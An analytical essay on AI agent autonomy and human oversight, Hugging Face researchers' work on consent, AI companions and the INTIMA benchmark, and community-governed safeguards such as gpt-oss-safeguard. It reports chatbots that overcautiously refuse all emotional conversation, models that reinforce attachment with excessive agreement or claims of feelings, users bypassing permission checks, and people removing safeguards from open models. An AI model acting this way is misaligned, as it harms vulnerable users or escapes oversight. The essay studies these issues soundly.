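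The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. But the gap is far too wide for these points to explain. A person who approves nearly everything has little control, and an agent that depends on such a person is closer to a fully autonomous one than the newsletter's argument allows. The result still does not justify full autonomy, because the automated check is itself a constraint the developer imposes.

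People oversee automated systems better when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In the missile alarm of 1980, people could compare the first warning system with a second, but a user looking at one line of code in the middle of a long task usually has nothing to compare it with.

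Some useful systems cannot wait for human approval. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, gives the example of driverless cars, which must avoid accidents in a split second, and accepts that their independence reduces human oversight. Such cars are compatible with the four authors' recommendation as long as their software stays within limits that people set beforehand. The authors' call for "meaningful human oversight" would then have to cover the design of those limits as well as decisions on the road.

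### Code-writing agents in ordinary use

Agents that write and run code are now everyday tools. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

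This use contradicts some of the February paper's stronger statements. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in the appendix that there is no way to verify or establish the trustworthiness of a fully autonomous agent. Users of coding agents can verify the work by testing and reading the code before they adopt it, though this depends heavily on what they know. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. By that measure, sessions succeeded 28% to 33% of the time when the user had at least intermediate expertise in the task, and 15% of the time for novices.

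The recommendation has failed if it is read as a ban on any agent that writes and runs new code. It still applies to agents that run code without effective limits, and some ordinary use is close to this. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Sandboxes can make such sessions much safer, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that they take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic now relies on automated checks for most actions but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

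## Consent, AI companions and who should set the safeguards

People can come to click "I agree" on a privacy policy as automatically as they approve an agent's next action. Pistilli wrote about this habit in *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?*, an essay she posted on the Hugging Face blog on 26 March 2025. Over the following months she posted more community articles, some with colleagues, on privacy, AI companions and safeguards. Most are about how much say people have over AI systems that learn from their data or that they confide in.

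### Why one agreement cannot cover every use

The essay is a short version of a book chapter that Pistilli wrote with Bruna Trevelin, also of Hugging Face. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) starts from medical ethics, where consent is valid only if the person is informed, acts voluntarily and is capable of deciding. A patient agrees to one operation, and the surgeon can describe its risks. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that generative AI undermines these conditions in three ways.

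The scope problem, as they call it, is that nobody can list the future uses of data when a person agrees to share it. For example, a voice actor might let a company train a speech model on audiobook recordings. The model could then give political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. Even an honest company could not list every such use in its terms, because the uses depend on what other people later ask the model to say.

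The temporality problem is about withdrawing consent. Training adjusts a model's numbers using all the data together, so the recordings leave traces that nobody can simply delete. Developers can make removal easier by training parts of a model on separate portions of the data and retraining only the affected part, but this does not take back speech that people have already generated and shared. In the essay, Pistilli wrote that AI cannot truly "unlearn" someone's data. She and Trevelin were more careful in the chapter, calling removal hard and perhaps impossible at a large scale.

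The autonomy trap is that agreeing now can limit a person's choices later. Someone who shares their financial history may help a lender build the algorithm that later refuses them a loan.

Some of the examples support a weaker claim than the one Pistilli and Trevelin make. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from more than 20 billion online photographs without anyone's consent. The voice actor agreed only to audiobooks, so using the voice for a political endorsement would break the agreement. Their best example is the American retailer Target, whose algorithm inferred a teenager's pregnancy from her shopping. No shopper could have foreseen what ordinary purchases would reveal, although the case did not involve generative AI.

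Near the end of the chapter, Pistilli and Trevelin mention a proposal by Catherine Flick that could solve part of the problem. Flick treats consent as giving up particular expectations. The actor gives up only the expectation that nobody will imitate their voice in audiobooks. Unforeseen uses are then forbidden by default, and the main difficulty is enforcing the limits. Pistilli and Trevelin think this view could be valuable, but do not develop it and end with open questions.

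The essay's practical remedies, which leave less for individuals to do themselves, include privacy-protecting default settings, intermediaries with a legal duty to act in people's interests, and collective bargaining. An actors' union, for example, can examine and bargain over terms that a single actor would probably have to accept or refuse. The American union SAG-AFTRA has already negotiated agreements with companies that make synthetic voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin say it is unclear how far these agreements protect actors.

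On 17 April, Pistilli posted *Consent by Design* (2025), a survey of consent practices on the Hub, and named no co-author when she announced it. One of its main examples is The Stack, BigCode's 67-terabyte collection of source code. Programmers can check whether it includes their code and ask for removal from future versions. But they have to find out and object themselves, which is the kind of burden she had criticised three weeks earlier. She reported that another opt-out registry, Spawning, had recorded about 80 million opt-outs, mostly through partnerships with platforms, and that only about 40,000 came from individual artists. HuggingChat, the company's chatbot, put less of a burden on users because it stored their conversations only so that they could return to them, and did not use them for training.

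### Advertising inside a conversation

On 1 September, after OpenAI hinted that ChatGPT might carry advertising, Pistilli and Kaffee posted *Advertisement, Privacy, and Intimacy* (2025). They argued that people tell chatbots about medical worries, money troubles and relationships because the conversation feels private, even though the provider may store and analyse it. Advertisers on social networks usually pay for space beside what people are reading, but a chatbot's sponsor could influence the advice itself. Someone who asks how to sleep better might be told to buy a sponsored supplement, in the same friendly tone as the rest of the answer. This is also a scope problem, because the person described their insomnia to get help and didn't agree to its use for selling them things.

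The two returned to the subject on 13 October in Tech Policy Press, after reports that Meta planned to use people's AI chats to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let’s Learn from Social Media Mistakes* (2025) judged that neither American nor European rules were fully ready for this, although the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques.

Pistilli and Kaffee's preferred alternative is open models. Open models work well for people who run them on their own computers, because conversations can stay there. They help much less when the model runs on someone else's server, where the host can still record chats or insert advertising. Pistilli and Kaffee accepted that open source is not "a silver bullet" and advised users to ask where an assistant runs.

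### How a model becomes a companion

Issue 7 of the newsletter had warned about humanlike agents. In *AI Personas* (7 May 2025), Pistilli showed how little it takes to make a model seem humanlike. She called it "our" post when announcing it but named no co-author. Some Hub users had made a swimming coach or a business companion by changing only the title and description around an unmodified model. Others had written a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

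The post compares how models from Mistral and Google replied to "I am feeling lonely" under different system prompts. With a general assistant's prompt, they offered personal-sounding support, such as "I'm here to listen". With an interviewer's prompt, the reply treated loneliness as part of the strain of job hunting. When the prompt was "you're just a coding assistant", one model still offered comfort, while the other said it was only a coding assistant and pointed to practical resources.

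Pistilli concluded that instructions alone can turn a model from a neutral tool into something that simulates care. The comparison supports this, although it consists of a few examples. It also shows that the choice of model matters, since two models with the same coding prompt responded differently to a lonely user.

*AI Companionship* followed on 21 July 2025. Kaffee probably co-wrote it, since it also appears in her list of articles. The post describes real benefits for people who are socially anxious or going through a difficult time, as well as the risks of dependency and isolation, and does not call for an end to AI companions. It mainly criticises the fact that developers test models on mathematics, coding and factual accuracy but have almost no standard way to test how they handle emotional attachment.

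### The INTIMA benchmark

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026), in *INTIMA*, offered such a test. They presented it at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, after releasing a first version in August 2025. To build it, Kaffee and colleagues collected 698 posts containing the word "companion" from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and selected 53 detailed personal accounts. They used these to identify ways in which people treat chatbots as companions. Three language models then wrote 368 test prompts covering 31 of these behaviours, in four categories:

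- *Assistant traits*: the user gives the chatbot a name or praises its humour.
- *Relationship and intimacy*: the user calls it a friend or says they love it.
- *Emotional investment*: the user says it has become more than a tool, or loses track of time while talking to it.
- *User vulnerabilities*: the user mentions loneliness, grief or a need for therapy.

Another model, Qwen-3, checked the responses for traits that reinforce companionship, such as excessive agreement or claims to have feelings, and for traits that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting human help. A response can have both. The table uses figures from the project's *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* to show the percentage of responses that reinforced companionship. The conference paper covers every model in the table except o3-mini, which Kaffee and colleagues tested for the first version.

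| Model | Assistant traits | Relationship and intimacy | Emotional investment | User vulnerabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 97.9 | 91.4 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| o4-mini | 90.9 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.5 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 78.3 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 88.1 | 84.9 | 71.7 | 53.6 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 48.3 | 35.7 | 59.5 |

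The key finding in Kaffee and colleagues' conference slides is that models set fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable. The leaderboard suggests this is true of only some models. Claude-4 reinforced companionship most often when users disclosed a vulnerability, but Phi-4 and o3-mini did so least often in those cases. The leaderboard does not count boundaries directly, but the first version of the paper reports that o3-mini and Phi-4 did relatively well at setting them with vulnerable users. A safer conclusion, which Kaffee and colleagues also draw, is that developers had no shared approach to vulnerable users.

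The method is limited because each model gave only one response per prompt and a single model judged them all. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a later study that reused INTIMA's categories, used three judges, and all three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. This is mildly reassuring, although it does not show how often two judges outvoted the third. The use of single prompts is a bigger problem, because attachment usually develops over many exchanges. Ibrahim et al. (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that most humanlike behaviours first appear only after several turns, so a single-prompt test probably misses many of them. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

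Lower scores are better on the leaderboard, so a chatbot that answered every mention of feelings with advice to see a professional would rank near the top. In September 2025, Pistilli gave almost exactly this behaviour as an example of bad safety design.

### The charge of paternalism

In *Preserving Agency*, posted under her name alone on 29 September 2025, Pistilli objects to a common approach to AI safety in which experts identify the risks, engineers build the safeguards, and users get a protected product without any say in it. Her example is an AI companion that refuses all emotional conversation and tells users to seek professional help, even if they only want to talk about a stressful day. She would prefer it to explain that it processes patterns in language and does not understand emotions, then offer to continue within those limits.

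Pistilli argued that paternalism can undermine the protection it is meant to provide. Users may feel that the system distrusts their judgment, and they lose confidence in it when it keeps intervening without explanation. Rules designed for the most vulnerable people also restrict everyone else. She proposed instead that communities help design safeguards from the start, and that developers publish how the safeguards work and revise them in response to feedback. For instance, teachers, students and administrators could work out the limits of an educational chatbot together.

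Pistilli's position was more moderate than the title, which sets community against "corporate control". When she announced the article on her profile, she wrote that top-down measures "will still be necessary in some cases". That concession matters a great deal for AI companions, but she did not say which cases she meant or who should identify them.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

A month later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that met some of her demands. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers give the model a written policy and a piece of content, and it returns a judgment with its reasoning. When the rules change, developers only have to rewrite the policy, whereas an ordinary safety classifier, which learns from thousands of labelled examples, needs retraining.

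Suppose a forum for bereaved people wants to allow messages about missing the dead but catch plans for self-harm. Its moderators write that rule for the model and test it on old messages. If the model flags a poem about grief, they can read its reasoning, see that the rule was worded too broadly and correct it the same day. OpenAI warned that the model can be slow, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples may be more accurate.

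In *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (3 November 2025), Pistilli and Kaffee welcomed the release as "a meaningful step" because anyone could inspect, adapt and run the tool. But OpenAI had not published the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems, so outsiders could use its method without being able to check what it counts as unsafe. Pistilli and Kaffee called for shared definitions of risk, public registries of safeguards, and governance that includes more than companies.

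They had ties to the model's release. Hugging Face hosts the model, and Pistilli had sat on the panel that unveiled it, according to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. ROOST, which develops open tools for online safety, worked on the release with OpenAI. Their involvement makes their criticism of the unpublished policies more credible, though it may also have encouraged the warm welcome.

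The tool also gives power mainly to developers. A company that earns money from long conversations can write a lenient policy for its companion app, and the app's users may never see that policy. Pistilli and Kaffee listed developer control among the tool's strengths, but for those users it could mean control by a different company.

### Objections to community control

Pistilli's example of the educational chatbot is a good test of her proposal. Suppose a school forms a group to write the chatbot's safeguards. Teachers want an alert whenever a student mentions self-harm, while students want to talk without being reported. To handle differences between communities, Pistilli proposes modular design, which lets each one combine the parts it needs. That would help two schools that disagree with each other, but the posts give no procedure for settling a disagreement within one school.

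A company could also come to dominate the group. The chatbot's supplier might send paid staff to every meeting, while most students come once and give up. Pistilli has a partial answer in "Dual Governance", a framework by Ghosh and co-authors in which regulators evaluate and certify tools that communities develop. Certification could stop a supplier from passing off its own preferences as the school's. But it also brings back top-down authority, and Pistilli does not explain in the posts how to choose members or limit companies' influence.

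Some students may need protection they would not choose. A lonely student who talks to the chatbot every night might switch off its suggestions to contact a friend. Pistilli accepted that a protocol may be essential for someone in crisis but intrusive for someone else, and she proposed systems that adapt to the user's needs. But the chatbot would have to infer from private conversations who is vulnerable, much as Target's algorithm inferred a pregnancy. She did not address how this conflicts with her work on consent. Her idea of the autonomy trap supports some safeguards that users did not choose, since a decision the student makes now may make it harder to choose freely later.

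A student could also run the open model at home and delete the safeguard. Pistilli answered a related worry, that publishing safeguards helps attackers. She replied that good security systems stay secure even when everyone knows how they work, and that malicious people can already build harmful tools. But a system with a public design is secure only while attackers lack the key, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer has full control of the model. People have used that control to remove the safeguards from many models on the Hub.

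The posts contain no direct answer to this, but a school could reduce the problem by running the chatbot on its own server. Students could then read the safeguards and propose changes without being able to switch them off alone. This would keep most of the openness Pistilli wants, though whoever runs the server would make the final decision.
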